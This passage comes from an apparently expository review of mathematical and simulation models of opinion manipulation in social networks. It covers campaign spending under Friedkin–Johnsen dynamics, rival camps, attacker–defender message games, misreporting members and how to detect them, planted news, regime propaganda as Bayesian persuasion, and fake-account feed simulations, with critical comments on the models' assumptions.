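| 0.1 | −1 | −0.08 |
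| 1 | −1 | −0.42 |
| 10 | −1 | −0.72 |

With the anchor, no budget spent on B can push the mean beyond about −0.78, because A and C keep part of their own views no matter how extreme B becomes.

Adding a rival campaigner doesn't fix this problem. Without anchors, if both campaigners spend on B, everyone ends at −1/3 whether the budgets are 0.02 for −1 and 0.01 for +1, or 2 and 1. The outcome of this contest depends only on the ratio of the two budgets, so it is the same whether the public hardly notices the campaigners or hears little else. With the anchor, the smaller budgets move the mean opinion to −0.009 and the larger ones move it to −0.20. An anchor-free model can still help to compare targets, but it is a poor guide to how much a real campaign would change opinions.

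### Where the solver spends

A campaigner's best spending plan is hard to compute in a large network because the spending changes the matrix that has to be inverted. Tumu and colleagues proved that the problem can be written as a difference-of-convex program, a class for which specialised software exists. That software did not perform very well, so they wrote their own solver. At each step, it holds the totals sᵢ fixed, which makes the problem linear, moves a small way towards the linear solution, and then recalculates the totals.

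Tumu and colleagues tested their solver on random networks of 10 to 1,000 people and scored each solver by its improvement over random spending. Theirs averaged 0.425, a standard nonlinear solver 0.454 and the difference-of-convex software 0.369. A genetic algorithm, which evolves solutions by trial and error, sometimes failed so badly that its average was −2.958. The researchers report that their solver came within 7% of the nonlinear solver's score at more than ten times the speed. The 7% is not a like-for-like comparison, because the nonlinear solver produced no solutions for networks of more than 100 people and the achievable improvement tends to shrink as networks grow. Only their solver finished networks of 900 and 1,000 people within 2,000 seconds.

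On 100 random networks of 100 people each, Tumu and colleagues compared the amount spent on each person with that person's eigenvector centrality, a measure that ranks people highly if they have strong ties to others who rank highly. Spending was flat across the bottom nine tenths of people and rose steeply in the top tenth. This did better than spending in proportion to centrality, scoring 0.500 against 0.423. A campaigner who knows the network should apparently ignore moderately well-connected people and concentrate on the best-connected.

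Centrality alone doesn't determine where the solver spends the budget, though. In one test network, a single person linked a group of five and a group of three. The solver spent most of the budget in the larger group and the rest on the member of the smaller group connected to the linking person. It spent nothing on the linking person, although someone in that position looks like an obvious target.

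The results of all these tests are best responses to rivals who spent at random, not equilibria. The gain from clever targeting rose until the budget reached 0.1 and then fell, and it was much smaller at a budget of 10. It fell because the rivals' budgets grew too, so their random messages made up a growing share of what people heard.

### Who is worth paying for

Dhamal, Ben-Ameur and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Investment Strategies for Competing Camps in a Social Network*, studied two rival camps under the Friedkin–Johnsen rule, so their public has anchors. They also treat spending differently. Each person gives the camps a fixed weight, and a camp's push on that person is this weight multiplied by what the camp spends there. The final opinions vᵢ then add up to

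Σᵢ vᵢ = Σᵢ rᵢgᵢvᵢ(0) + Σᵢ rᵢcᵢxᵢ − Σᵢ rᵢdᵢyᵢ

Here gᵢ is person i's anchor weight and vᵢ(0) is their starting opinion. The camp at +1 spends xᵢ on person i, who gives it weight cᵢ, and the camp at −1 spends yᵢ and gets weight dᵢ. The influence score rᵢ is the total change across the network when something pushes i's opinion by one unit. It counts i, the people who listen to i, the people who listen to them, and so on.

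A camp should spend its whole budget on the person with the highest influence times receptiveness. In the three-person network, suppose everyone gives half their weight to neighbours and the other half to their starting opinion and the camps. B's influence score is then 2.67, while A and C each score 1.67. If all three are equally receptive, B is the best target. If A is twice as receptive as B, A is a better target than B, with a product of 3.33 to B's 2.67.

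This choice doesn't depend on the rival's spending, anybody's starting opinion or who moves first. That convenient result follows from a somewhat doubtful assumption that money shifts a convinced supporter as far as it shifts an opponent, so a big enough budget can push an opinion past +1. Dhamal and colleagues also analysed a version in which a camp can spend at most one unit on each person. This keeps opinions between −1 and +1, so they can represent the chance of voting one way or the other. The camp then works down the ranking until its money runs out.

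Under one common way of assigning weights, everyone is an equally good target. Suppose each person divides their attention equally among their contacts, their own starting opinion and the two camps. In the three-person network, A has one contact and gives each source a quarter, while B has two contacts and gives each source a fifth. Their influence scores are 4/3 for A and 5/3 for B, and multiplying each score by the person's receptiveness gives 1/3 for both. Popular people have more listeners but give each source less attention, and the two effects cancel. Dhamal and colleagues proved that this happens in every such network as long as attention is mutual, so a camp that spends its budget on people picked at random does as well as it would with any other choice of targets.

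This is hard to reconcile with advice to concentrate on the top tenth. Both results are correct for the weights they assume, and the shape of the network isn't enough to determine which weights apply. A campaigner would also need to know how much well-connected people listen to strangers, which a map of who follows whom doesn't show.

Putting everything on one person also depends on returns that never diminish. If the tenth advertisement does less than the first, the budget should spread out. Dhamal and colleagues let influence grow as the t-th root of spending and found that the best amount for each person is proportional to

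(rᵢcᵢ)^(t/(t−1))

In the three-person network with equal receptiveness, B gets the whole budget when t is 1, 56% when t is 2, and 46% when t is 10. Even with very steeply diminishing returns, B gets more than a third.

### Taking the best places first

The order of moves starts to matter once attention is scarce. If a person will listen to at most one unit of campaigning from both sides combined, the camp that moves first can use up the attention of the people its rival most wants to reach. Dhamal and colleagues showed that the first camp should weigh the value of blocking its rival alongside a target's value to itself.

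They measured the advantage of moving first on two networks, a 34-member karate club that the anthropologist Wayne Zachary described in 1977 and a group of 15,233 physicists linked by joint papers. They generated the camps' weights at random. In the karate club, with a budget of 5 for each side, opinions added up to +1.54 when the positive camp moved first and −0.89 when the negative camp did. Among the physicists, with a budget of 100 for each side, the totals were +7.48 and −3.68. The camp that moved first came out ahead in both networks, but changing the order shifted the average opinion by about 0.07 in the karate club and less than 0.001 among the physicists. The advantage disappeared in the physicists' network when people gave 90% of their weight to the camps and their own starting opinions, leaving little for one another.

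A cap on spending per person can also help the side that gains less from its best target. Among the physicists, the negative camp needed 136.5 units to cancel the positive camp's 100 when each camp could spend everything on one person. With a cap of one unit per person, it needed only 102.7.

The camp that moves first may have less information. Dhamal and colleagues considered a camp that doesn't know exactly how receptive people are and prepares for the worst case. In the karate club, it still spent all its money on one person until the possible error in each individual's receptiveness exceeded 60%. Above that, it spread its money. So the first mover didn't need very precise information about people's receptiveness, at least in a club of 34 whose network it knew completely.

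### Early money and late money

A campaign can also choose when to spend. *A Two Phase Investment Game for Competitive Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks* (Dhamal, Ben-Ameur and colleagues, 2018) models this choice over two phases. Opinions settle in the first phase and become the anchors for the second. Someone who leans towards a camp after the first phase also gives that camp more weight in the second, and its rival less.

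A camp with no rival has to divide its money between a first phase, which builds sympathy, and a second, which takes advantage of it. If people give little weight to their anchors, the effect of early spending fades, and nearly all the money should go into the second phase. As anchors get stronger, more should go into the first. Among the 15,233 physicists, an even split was close to the best when anchors were moderate or strong and the camp spent on the best-connected person.

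Competition pushes spending earlier. In the karate club network, when anchors were strong and both sides played their equilibrium strategies, both spent everything in the first phase. The equations suggest that this happens because money held back is useful mainly for multiplying a lead, and in an even contest neither side has one. A camp that holds back while its rival spends will also face a less receptive public later. This result comes from a single network of 34 people, because finding the equilibrium on a much larger one would take too much computation.

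If this held for real publics, corrections issued after a rumour is established would face two disadvantages. People would already lean towards the rumour, and they would pay less attention to anyone disputing it. But the second effect is an assumption of the model, so experiments would need to test whether people who believe a claim do discount corrections.

Bastopcu, Etesami and Başar (2023), in *Online and Offline Dynamic Influence Maximization Games Over Social Networks*, treat timing as a question of which audiences are worth spending on. A campaigner has one budget for many campaign opportunities. At each one, it meets a new audience with a new mix of opinions, spends some of the budget, and collects its reward after people have talked among themselves for a while. Only the remaining budget carries over to the next audience.

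For a lone campaigner, the best amount to spend on a person is

√(ρ(1 − x)/θ) − 1

or nothing if this is negative, up to any cap on spending per person. Here ρ is the person's influence on the final result, x is how far they already agree on a scale from 0 to 1, and θ is the value of the last unit of budget. For example, if θ is 0.25 and everyone has an influence of 1, a complete sceptic gets 1 unit, someone halfway gets 0.41, and someone at 0.75 or above gets nothing. Someone halfway with twice the influence gets as much as the sceptic. In contrast to Dhamal and colleagues' linear rule, this one stops a campaigner from preaching to the converted, because each unit achieves less as a person approaches full agreement.

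θ depends on audiences the campaigner hasn't met yet, so Bastopcu and colleagues give a method that adjusts an estimate of θ during the campaign. Over K opportunities, its average shortfall compared with a campaigner who knows the future shrinks at least as fast as 1/√K, so quadrupling K halves the guaranteed limit. If two rivals both use the method and have the right information about each other, their play approaches an equilibrium at the same rate. A campaigner with hundreds of small opportunities, such as daily advertising auctions, would therefore lose little by not knowing the future, but the guarantee is of almost no use to one fighting a single election.

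### A defender who answers each message

In the models so far, each campaigner's position was fixed, so campaigners chose whom to talk to but not what to say. Bayiz, Amini and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Network Topology on the Equilibria of Influence-Opinion Games*, let them choose the message. Opinions are points on a plane. In each round, an attacker who wants to pull the population towards a target point picks the position of its message. A defender who wants everyone to keep their initial opinions sees that choice and replies with another message. This is a Stackelberg game with the attacker as leader, and it resembles the way rebuttals usually follow rumours.

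Both messages then spread through the network. The defender's message counts as +1 and the attacker's as −1, and each person adds up what they receive. An anchor pulls everyone back towards their starting opinion, and this is the only pull on someone who has heard equally from both sides. Someone who has heard more from one side also shifts towards a mixture of the two messages that favours that side. People's contacts then change, because the chance that two people interact depends on how close their opinions are.

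The exact equilibrium can't feasibly be computed for thousands of people, so Bayiz and colleagues approximated it. They grouped people into clusters and had each player assume that its opponent reasons one step less deeply. They ran the game on an artificial network of 3,000 people and on a Facebook network of 4,038. In both, the attacker drew nearby clusters towards its goal instead of trying to move everyone, while the defender kept most of the other clusters in place. On the artificial network, the attacker had a goal in only one of the two dimensions of opinion, and it used the other to get close to a large cluster. Similarly, a foreign operation might talk about a local football club before it mentions sanctions.

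The main finding is that the attacker did best at intermediate levels of homophily. When people interacted only with others almost identical to themselves, the attacker's message couldn't spread. When everyone interacted equally with everyone, both messages reached the same people and cancelled out. On the artificial network, as homophily weakened, the attacker first split the population by winning over one part of it. Past a certain point it drew most people to its target, then gradually lost them as homophily weakened further. Bayiz and colleagues conclude that a platform which adjusts homophily without knowing its current level could make things worse.

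The warning is reasonable, but the shape of the curve depends heavily on the model's assumptions. A single parameter controls both how similar friends are and how widely a campaigner's message reaches beyond people who already agree with it. On a real platform these can vary separately, since an advertiser can pay to reach people it has nothing in common with. The two messages also cancel out in a fully mixed network only if they hold people's interest for about equally long. If a false story stayed interesting for longer than its correction, the network would lean towards the attacker.

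The Facebook result warrants even more caution because the experiment combined real friendships with invented opinions. Bayiz and colleagues took each person's starting opinion from a layout algorithm that places connected people near one another, which guarantees that friends agree at the start. The attacker's advantage also fluctuated more on this network than on the artificial one, which Bayiz and colleagues attribute to their approximations.

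### Manipulators inside the network

Some of the people who distort a debate are ordinary members of it. Jalan and Papachristou (2026), in *Opinion Dynamics with Multiple Adversaries*, model members who pretend to hold a different starting opinion from their real one. They have no budget and no common plan. Each wants two things from the final outcome, which are to express something close to their true view and to agree with their neighbours. The cost to person i is

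(1 − αᵢ) Σⱼ wᵢⱼ(zᵢ − zⱼ)² + αᵢ(zᵢ − sᵢ)²

where zᵢ is the opinion that i ends up expressing, sᵢ is i's true view, and αᵢ is how much i cares about the true view compared with agreement. Honest people adjust zᵢ until they can't lower this cost, which produces a form of the Friedkin–Johnsen rule. Manipulators instead announce a false sᵢ, and everyone, including themselves, then behaves as if it were true.

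Suppose two friends have true views of +1 and −1, a listening weight of 1, and α = 0.5. If both are honest, they end up expressing +1/3 and −1/3, at a cost of 0.44 each. If only the first friend exaggerates, that friend's best claim is +1.4. They then express +0.6 and −0.2, and the first friend's cost falls to 0.40 while the second's rises to 0.64. If both can exaggerate, in equilibrium they claim +1.5 and −1.5 and express +0.5 and −0.5, at a cost of 0.625 each. Both are worse off than if they had both been honest, and the gap between their expressed opinions is 50% wider.

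Jalan and Papachristou define the price of misreporting as the total cost with lying divided by the total cost without it. In this example it is 1.41. They proved an upper limit on this ratio for the case in which everybody lies and has the same α. The limit is low when nobody has very many connections and when people care about their true views.

They then simulated manipulation on three real datasets: 548 Twitter users who discussed the 2013 Delhi election, 556 users of Reddit's politics forum, and 1,490 American political blogs. The Twitter and Reddit opinions came from automatic analysis of the tone of posts, and each blog counted as +1 if conservative and −1 if liberal. When just the most central 1% of members misreported their opinions, polarisation and disagreement could rise by several orders of magnitude. Adding more manipulators sometimes reduced disagreement, because they pulled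 against each other. The effects mostly shrank as people gave more weight to their own views. When the most central half of the blogs misreported, more liberal blogs than conservative ones switched sides. The model applies the same rule to both camps, so this difference must come from the pattern of links.

The very large numbers arise for much the same reason as the tiny-budget result. The model doesn't limit how extreme a claim can be. If someone's starting view counts for a tenth of what they finally say, they have to overstate that view by ten units to shift their final statement by one, and an opponent in the same position will do the same. Real people who did this would lose their audience, but listeners in the model can't stop believing someone. The connections between people and their approximate opinions come from records, but all the lying was simulated.

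Jalan and Papachristou also propose ways for a platform to catch manipulators. If the platform knows the network and how stubborn people are, it can work backwards from the opinions people express to the starting opinions they must have claimed. It then tests whether the average claim differs from the historical average. This test made no errors in their simulations, but it would miss the two friends, because their claims of +1.5 and −1.5 have the same average as their true opinions. A second method looks for individuals whose claims don't fit what their background predicts. It identifies every manipulator when the network consists of two communities, everyone's true view depends only on their community, and the manipulators number less than a seventeenth of the larger community.

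## Theory: audiences that learn, doubt and choose their sources

In the models described so far, people average or copy whatever reaches them, and no opinion is more accurate than any other. In other models, people try to discover a fact, such as whether a vaccine is safe. Researchers can then measure how far a campaign pulls people away from the truth, and whether people judge more accurately when they know that someone may be misleading them.

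### Forceful people and the consensus

*Spread of Misinformation in Social Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and ParandehGheibi, 2009) represents each person's belief as a number and defines the correct answer as the average of everyone's starting beliefs. People meet in pairs, and normally both move to the midpoint of their two beliefs. This leaves the overall average unchanged, so a connected society of ordinary people eventually agrees on exactly the correct answer.

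Some people in the model are forceful, meaning that in some of their meetings, the other person moves most or all of the way to the forceful person's belief, while the forceful person's own belief stays the same. Unlike the stubborn agents in earlier models, forceful people sometimes listen, so everyone still reaches a consensus eventually. The belief they agree on depends on the order in which people happen to meet. On average, it is a weighted sum of the starting beliefs, with equal weights if nobody is forceful.

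In one of their examples, six people form two groups of three. Everyone in a group knows each other, and the only link between the groups is between Lena in the first and Omar in the second. In half of the meetings that Omar starts with Lena, he adopts her belief and hers doesn't change. Each member of Lena's group then has a weight of 1.25/6 in the expected consensus, and each member of Omar's has 0.75/6. If Lena's group starts at 1 and Omar's at 0, the correct answer is 0.5 but the expected consensus is 0.625. Lena's two friends gain as much influence as she does, although neither knows anyone in the other group, because the three keep averaging their beliefs and Lena passes the result to Omar.

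If one of Lena's friends is forceful towards the other instead, their weights become 1.18/6 and 0.82/6 and nobody else's changes. With the same starting beliefs, the expected consensus is still 0.5. Forceful people distort the consensus most at a bottleneck, where they influence outsiders but hear mainly from people they have already influenced. In a well-connected network, the rest of society moderates their beliefs before they spread far. Acemoglu and colleagues showed that the distortion shrinks towards zero as such a network grows, if the number of forceful people and the influence of each stay fixed.

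These forceful people start with an honest piece of evidence, like everyone else. They are not propagandists, because they don't know the right answer or choose a message. The model describes an overconfident commentator better than a troll farm.

### Planted news among honest news

*When is Society Susceptible to Manipulation?*, by Mostagir, Ozdaglar and Siderius, adds a campaigner who knows the truth and wants people to believe the opposite. For example, the campaigner might know that a vaccine is safe but want people to refuse it.

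1. Everyone receives a stream of honest ("organic") news items. Each item is correct with a fixed probability, which is above one half for anyone who pays attention to the news.
2. The campaigner chooses whom to target and pays a fixed price per person. Targeted people also receive planted items, which always report that the vaccine is risky. They cannot tell planted items from organic ones.
3. Each person forms a view from their own news using Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. They treat every item as honest.
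4. Each person's belief is then a weighted average of that view, with weight θ, and their friends' beliefs, with weight 1 − θ.
5. A few knowledgeable people know that the vaccine is safe and never change their minds.
6. At the end, a person accepts the vaccine if their belief that it is safe is above (1 + b)/2.

The number b measures how attractive refusal is for reasons other than safety. If b is 0, people vaccinate when they think the vaccine is more than 50% likely to be safe, and if b is 0.5, that threshold rises to 75%.

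The third step gives the campaigner a lot of power. If organic news is right 70% of the time and three in every ten items are planted, only 49% of the items a targeted person reads will report that the vaccine is safe. Someone who treats thousands of such items as independent, honest evidence becomes practically certain that the vaccine is risky. Their friends may then correct this belief or come to share it.

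### Why moderate societies are the most open to manipulation

The outcome depends on θ, the weight that people give their own news. Suppose that in a large population, people divide the rest of their attention evenly among everyone else, and a tenth of those they listen to are knowledgeable. Let b be 0.6, so that people refuse the vaccine once they think there is at least a 20% chance that it is risky. Targeting a person costs the campaigner 1.5 times what it gains from one refusal, so the campaign is worthwhile only if people it didn't target also refuse.

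| Weight on own news (θ) | False belief of someone not targeted, if everyone else is | Can the campaign pay? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8% | No |
| 0.3 | 51% | Yes, targeting 40% wins everyone |
| 0.9 | 9% | No |

When θ is 0.01, people nearly ignore the news, so the knowledgeable people's view prevails. When θ is 0.9, planted news convinces the people it reaches, but they have little effect on anyone else, so the campaigner would have to pay to reach each person they want to convince. At values in between, people take in enough planted news to be misled and listen to one another enough to spread it. Mostagir and colleagues proved that if b is above one half, there is a price at which this pattern appears on any network that includes a knowledgeable person and someone with no direct link to one.

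The pattern depends on how much targeting costs. If it costs almost nothing, the campaigner targets everyone, and putting more weight on one's own news always makes things worse. Online messages are cheap enough that this may often be the more relevant case.

Scepticism can backfire for the same reason. Mostagir and colleagues also considered people who suspect that some of their news is planted and therefore rely more on their friends, which is equivalent to lowering θ. In the table, a society whose suspicion lowered θ from 0.9 to 0.3 would become easier to manipulate. Extreme scepticism protects people if everyone shares it, but a lone sceptic can still absorb planted news through credulous friends. When targeting is nearly free, more scepticism always helps.

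### Why dense networks resist

Mostagir and colleagues found that in a dense network, a fixed number of knowledgeable people can protect everyone, wherever they are and however large the network is. In the densest case everyone listens to everyone, and each person gives their own news the same weight as each friend. If the campaigner targets everybody and there are m knowledgeable people, everyone else's belief in the falsehood settles at

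1/(m + 1)

Ordinary friends only pass on a mixture of what they have heard, so each person's own news competes with m people who know the truth. If b is 0.5, three such people are enough, whether the population is a thousand or a million.

A ring is the opposite case. Each person listens to one neighbour and gives that neighbour as much weight as their own news. If the campaigner targets everyone, the person who listens to a knowledgeable neighbour ends up 50% convinced of the falsehood, the next person 75%, and the one after that 87.5%. The number of knowledgeable people needed to protect a ring grows in proportion to the population, and they have to be evenly spaced.

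Mostagir and colleagues then blended the two networks, taking a share η of every weight from the complete network and the rest from the ring. When few people are knowledgeable, there is a phase transition at a critical η. Below it, the number of people manipulated grows without limit as the population grows, and above it the campaigner can manipulate nobody. The critical η can be very high. It is about 0.995 when there are 1,000 people, ten of them knowledgeable, b is 0.5 and the targeting cost is low.

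It is so high because even a small share of the ring's weights gives people's own news far more influence than it has in the complete network. In the complete network, someone with 999 contacts gives their own news a weight of only one in a thousand, so planted news hardly matters. If people with that many contacts still gave their own news a weight of 0.3, everyone else would end up about 99% convinced of the falsehood with three knowledgeable people in the network. The result therefore depends on people giving less weight to their own news as they gain contacts.

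In *Social Inequality and the Spread of Misinformation*, Mostagir and Siderius applied the model to communities with unequal access to knowledgeable people. If targeting is nearly free, partly separated communities can be manipulated more than completely separated ones, because the campaigner can use one community to influence another, and full mixing is safest. But if targeting is expensive, some separation can protect everyone. In one example, 3% of the first community, 1% of the second and none of the third are knowledgeable. When the three mix freely, the campaigner profits by targeting everyone. With some separation, the first community becomes too hard to mislead, so the campaigner has to cut its spending to stay profitable. That frees the second community from manipulation, and targeting only the third is then unprofitable.

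### An audience that knows the news is slanted

In Mostagir and colleagues' model, readers get news without spending time or money, and in the basic version they do not suspect deception. Sonin (2025), in *Authoritarian Propaganda and Social Networks*, instead assumed that citizens know exactly how biased the state media are and that reading the news takes time or money, so they can choose not to read it.

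Sonin built on Bayesian persuasion, a model that the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow published in 2011. A sender commits in advance to a rule for what it will report, and the audience knows the rule and draws the correct conclusions. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a country's leader is competent. Citizens want to support a competent leader and oppose an incompetent one, so without any news they oppose the leader. The regime wants their support either way. Its media always call a competent leader competent, and they call an incompetent leader competent with probability β, the slant.

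If reading is free, the regime can set β at 2/3. Good news then appears 40% of the time because the leader is competent and another 40% because of the slant. A citizen who sees good news thinks the leader is as likely to be competent as not, which is just enough for support. The regime therefore gets support 80% of the time from citizens it has not deceived about its methods. Pure propaganda would not achieve this, because citizens would ignore news that was always good.

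A reading cost limits the slant further. A citizen gains 1 from making the right choice, so without news they can expect 0.6. Reading adds

0.4 − 0.6β

If reading lowers the citizen's payoff by 0.1, the citizen reads only if β is at most 0.5, and supports the leader 70% of the time. With two citizens who never talk to each other, the leader therefore has an expected 1.4 supporters.

Now suppose that when one citizen reads the news, it passes to the other with probability p. Each has a reason to let the other do the reading. The regime can respond in two ways. It can make the news more honest, so that both still find it worth reading, and expected support is then

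1.6 − 0.2/(1 − p)

Alternatively, it can keep the slant at 0.5 and settle for one reader, who passes the news on when the link works. Support is then 0.7(1 + p).

| Chance that news passes (p) | Readers | Slant | Expected support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.50 | 1.40 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 0.43 | 1.31 |
| 0.59 | 2 or 1 | 0.26 or 0.50 | 1.11 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.26 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.40 |

Propaganda works best when citizens are isolated or when news always passes between them, and worst when it passes only some of the time. Sonin suggests this may help to explain why the Soviet Union discouraged even non-political gatherings outside official channels. In the model's example, though, isolation works no better for the regime than free conversation. If some citizens found reading more burdensome than others, free conversation would suit the regime better, because only the person who found it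 least burdensome would have to read.

The same incentives change whom the regime should target. Suppose a well-connected person has two friends who don't know each other, and news passes along each link half the time. Expected support is 1.4 out of 3 if only the well-connected person reads, and 1.83 if the two friends read instead. A popular reader gives everyone around them a reason not to read, whereas two readers at the edge of the network only slightly reduce each other's incentive. Tumu and colleagues' solver, by contrast, allocated most of the budget to the best-connected people, in a model where the audience could not choose whether to listen.

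Sonin's regime must also stick to its rule. In practice, a government might appoint biased editors but sometimes overrule them and order good news. Citizens who expect this will read only if the editors are more honest the rest of the time. In the example with a reading cost of 0.1, the regime loses nothing if it overrules its editors up to half the time, but nobody reads if it overrules them more often.

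### Why density matters differently

In Mostagir and colleagues' model, extra links expose people to those who know the truth and, when people weight their sources equally, reduce the influence of planted news. In Sonin's model, citizens have no independent source of truth and can pass on only the regime's own news. A link matters there because someone who can hear the news from others has less reason to read it. When citizens talk to each other a moderate amount, the regime reports more honestly because it has to work harder to keep its readers.

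Kerman, Tenev and Zabarnyi (2025), in *Persuasion Gains and Losses from Peer Communication*, found a third effect. Their sender also faces a rational audience but can send each person a different private message, and people see the messages their direct contacts receive. In their example, a company needs five of nine clients to adopt a product that has a one-in-three chance of being good. Clients adopt if they think it is at least as likely to be good as bad.

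If the product is bad, the company can fool each client at most half the time, because clients would stop trusting a recommendation if it fooled them more often. It can therefore fool an average of 4.5 clients. Its best plan is to fool exactly five clients 90% of the time. Including the cases where the product is good, it succeeds with probability 14/15.

| Who shares messages | Links | Probability of success |
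|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 14/15 (93%) |
| Four pairs, one client alone | 4 | 8/9 (89%) |
| A circle | 9 | 14/15 (93%) |
| Everybody | 36 | 2/3 (67%) |

Clients in a pair see the same messages and make the same choice, so the company sometimes has to fool six when five would be enough. On a circle, each client sees a different set of three messages, and the company can again arrange to fool exactly five. When every client sees every message, the company must fool all nine or none. More communication can therefore help or hurt the sender, depending on whether it makes people's information identical. But the sender needs a complete map of the network to exploit this.

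### Two communicators

*A game of information* (Brody, 2026) models two rival campaigns that send noisy messages about the same yes-or-no question to a Bayesian audience, which combines them rationally. At first neither campaign lies. Each chooses only how clear its messages are, from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the clearest its budget allows). If campaign A is ahead, it would win if the audience learned nothing more, so it wants the combined messages to be as uninformative as possible, while campaign B wants them to be as informative as possible.

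If the errors in the two sides' messages are uncorrelated, A sends only noise and B is as clear as it can be. If the errors are correlated, for instance because both sides rely on the same faulty polls, pure noise from A helps B, because the public can use it to estimate the shared error and subtract that error from B's messages. With a correlation of 0.6, this would raise the clarity of the combined information from 1 to 1.25. A does better by sending some information, with a clarity of 0.6, which brings the combined clarity back to 1. Above a correlation of about 0.71, the equilibrium is mixed, meaning that a player randomises. At 0.8, A chooses a clarity of 0.625, while B sends pure noise 22% of the time and is fully clear otherwise.

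Brody then lets B add disinformation, a constant bias in its messages that the public doesn't know exists. This normally pushes opinion in the direction of the bias. But if the errors are correlated and B's messages are much less clear than A's, the public uses B's messages mainly to estimate the shared error. It then mistakes the bias for error and corrects A's messages in the opposite direction. With a correlation of 0.8, this happens whenever B's clarity is less than 0.8 times A's, so A can reverse the effect of the disinformation by making its own messages clearer.

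B can anticipate this and bias its messages the other way. For some correlations of at least 0.5, Brody finds a mixed equilibrium in which B switches at random between pure noise and full clarity and reverses its bias to match. For other positive correlations, both sides are as clear as they can be. These reversals require the odd assumption that the public knows exactly how the two sides' errors are related but never suspects that one side is lying. If the public knew the size of the bias, it would subtract it from the messages.

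Lukyanov and Makhmudova (2025), in *Public Communication in Regime Change games*, studied two communicators whose audience has to decide whether to revolt. Citizens want to join only if the revolt will succeed, so each needs to judge how strong the regime is. A citizen's impression of its strength is

actual strength + regime propaganda − opposition counter-propaganda + random error

Citizens take this impression at face value and attack if it is below a threshold. Some partisans attack regardless. The regime falls if the share of the population that attacks is at least as large as the regime's strength.

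A unit of propaganda makes the regime look one unit stronger to everyone, which is equivalent to lowering the point at which citizens attack by one unit. Counter-propaganda does the reverse. For example, suppose 20% of people are partisans and the cost of attacking is half the benefit of a successful revolt. Without propaganda, the regime falls if its strength is below 0.6. If citizens' errors in judging its strength are typically about 0.1, propaganda of 0.1 lowers this threshold to about 0.52, so a regime with a strength of 0.55 survives because of it. If the errors are ten times larger, the same propaganda lowers the threshold only to 0.58. Better-informed citizens are easier to manipulate here because their impressions agree more closely, so a small shift changes many decisions.

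Neither side spends anything when the regime's strength is below 0 or above 1, because the outcome is then certain. Lukyanov and Makhmudova also conclude that a regime on the brink of collapse uses no propaganda while the opposition does. This contradicts the case they solve in full, where both sides spend the same positive amount at the tipping point.

### Credulous and rational audiences

Lukyanov and Makhmudova defend their assumption that citizens are credulous as a useful benchmark and a fair description of people overwhelmed by conflicting stories, but concede that it may exaggerate the power of propaganda. Acemoglu and colleagues explain that a rational listener who thinks a speaker is probably trying to mislead them will hardly change their mind, which limits how much misinformation can spread.

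No sender can change the average belief of an audience that understands how the news is made. When Sonin's single citizen reads news with a slant of 0.5, good news arrives 70% of the time and raises their belief that the leader is competent from 40% to 57%. Bad news arrives 30% of the time and lowers it to zero. The average is still 40%, but the citizen now supports the leader 70% of the time instead of never. A study that scores campaigns by average opinion, as the games in the previous section do, would therefore find no effect on such an audience, even if the propaganda kept a government in power.

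The two kinds of audience also call for different remedies. Teaching more people the truth protects a credulous public, at least in a dense network. Warning people about hidden bias would defeat Brody's disinformation, but it would not help Sonin's citizens, who already know about the slant. Sonin's regime would benefit if state news took less effort to read, because citizens would tolerate more slant. If reading took no effort, support from a single citizen would rise from 70% to 80%.

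Full rationality is a demanding assumption, because Sonin's citizens must know the exact slant and, in the main model, the whole network and who else is reading. Sonin shows that the last two requirements can be relaxed. If people know only how many contacts they have and the overall distribution of contacts, those with few contacts read and those with many rely on their friends.

*Navigating the Lobbying Landscape* (2025) models an intermediate case, in which people update their beliefs much as Bayesians would but treat each message from others as independent evidence. Someone who hears the same rumour from five friends may therefore count it five times, even if all five got it from one source. This mistake would make a network of fake accounts useful even against people who reason carefully about each message.

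Models with credulous audiences seem better suited to covert operations, and models with rational audiences to open propaganda. Viewers of a state broadcaster often know who owns it and can discount its reports or switch it off, whereas someone reading a post by a troll posing as a neighbour doesn't know there is anything to discount. This argument rests on plausibility, and laboratory tests of how people learn from one another are a better guide.

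## Simulations with rule-following agents

Theorists usually keep their equations solvable by assuming that everyone follows the same rule, has a fixed set of contacts, and takes in every message they receive. Simulations don't require these assumptions, so agents in an agent-based model can differ in how trusting they are, read only the top of a crowded feed, and drop friends who disagree with them.

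The outcome of a single run may be a fluke, so researchers repeat each setting with fresh random numbers. If a campaign's true success rate is 50%, the rate measured over 20 runs will usually be within about 22 percentage points of it, and the rate over 1,000 runs within about 3. But extra runs can't show whether a result depends on an arbitrary choice, such as how many friends each agent has. To test that, researchers use sensitivity analysis, in which they change a parameter, run the simulation again and see whether the result still holds.

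### Limited attention and the value of hubs

*Manipulating the Online Marketplace of Ideas* (Lou, Flammini and Menczer, 2019) simulates fake accounts on a platform like Twitter. Every account has a feed of limited length. When an account's turn comes, it either posts something new or reposts an item from its feed. The item goes to the top of its followers' feeds and pushes older items off the bottom. Each item has a quality and an appeal. Real people can't see quality, so their probability of reposting an item is proportional to its appeal. The quality of their own posts equals the appeal. Items from fake accounts have zero quality but can be as appealing as any other item, or more so.

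The main measure of harm is the average quality of the items that circulate among real people. Lou and colleagues ran 20 simulations per setting on networks of 10,000 accounts, varying how deceptive the fake items were and what share of the fake accounts people followed. Quality dropped abruptly once people followed about 1% of the fake accounts, and beyond that point making the fake items more deceptive made little difference. If there were 1,000 fake accounts, 1% would mean each person followed about ten of them.

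A later version of the model, SimSoM, runs on a follower network from a real platform, as Kiowa County Press' *How foreign operations are manipulating social media to influence your views* explains. Its fake accounts can also flood the network by posting in bulk. Under the feed's rules, an account that posts more fills more of its followers' feeds, so flooding could work even if the posts are no more appealing. Suppose someone follows ten accounts, one of them fake. The fake account supplies a tenth of the feed if all ten post equally often, and 53% if it posts ten times as often as each of the others.

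Lou and colleagues also tested whether fake accounts do more damage when popular people follow them. Below the 1% level, targeting popular people did more damage than targeting people at random if only a quarter of people's actions were new posts, so that most of what circulated was reposts. It made hardly any difference if three quarters were new posts, which Lou and colleagues consider more realistic. Above 1%, targeting popular people did less damage, because their feeds filled with junk until they couldn't get any worse, while less popular people's feeds stayed relatively free of it. This result depends on a score averaged over everyone, which might not matter to a campaigner who only wanted one story to reach a few prominent journalists.

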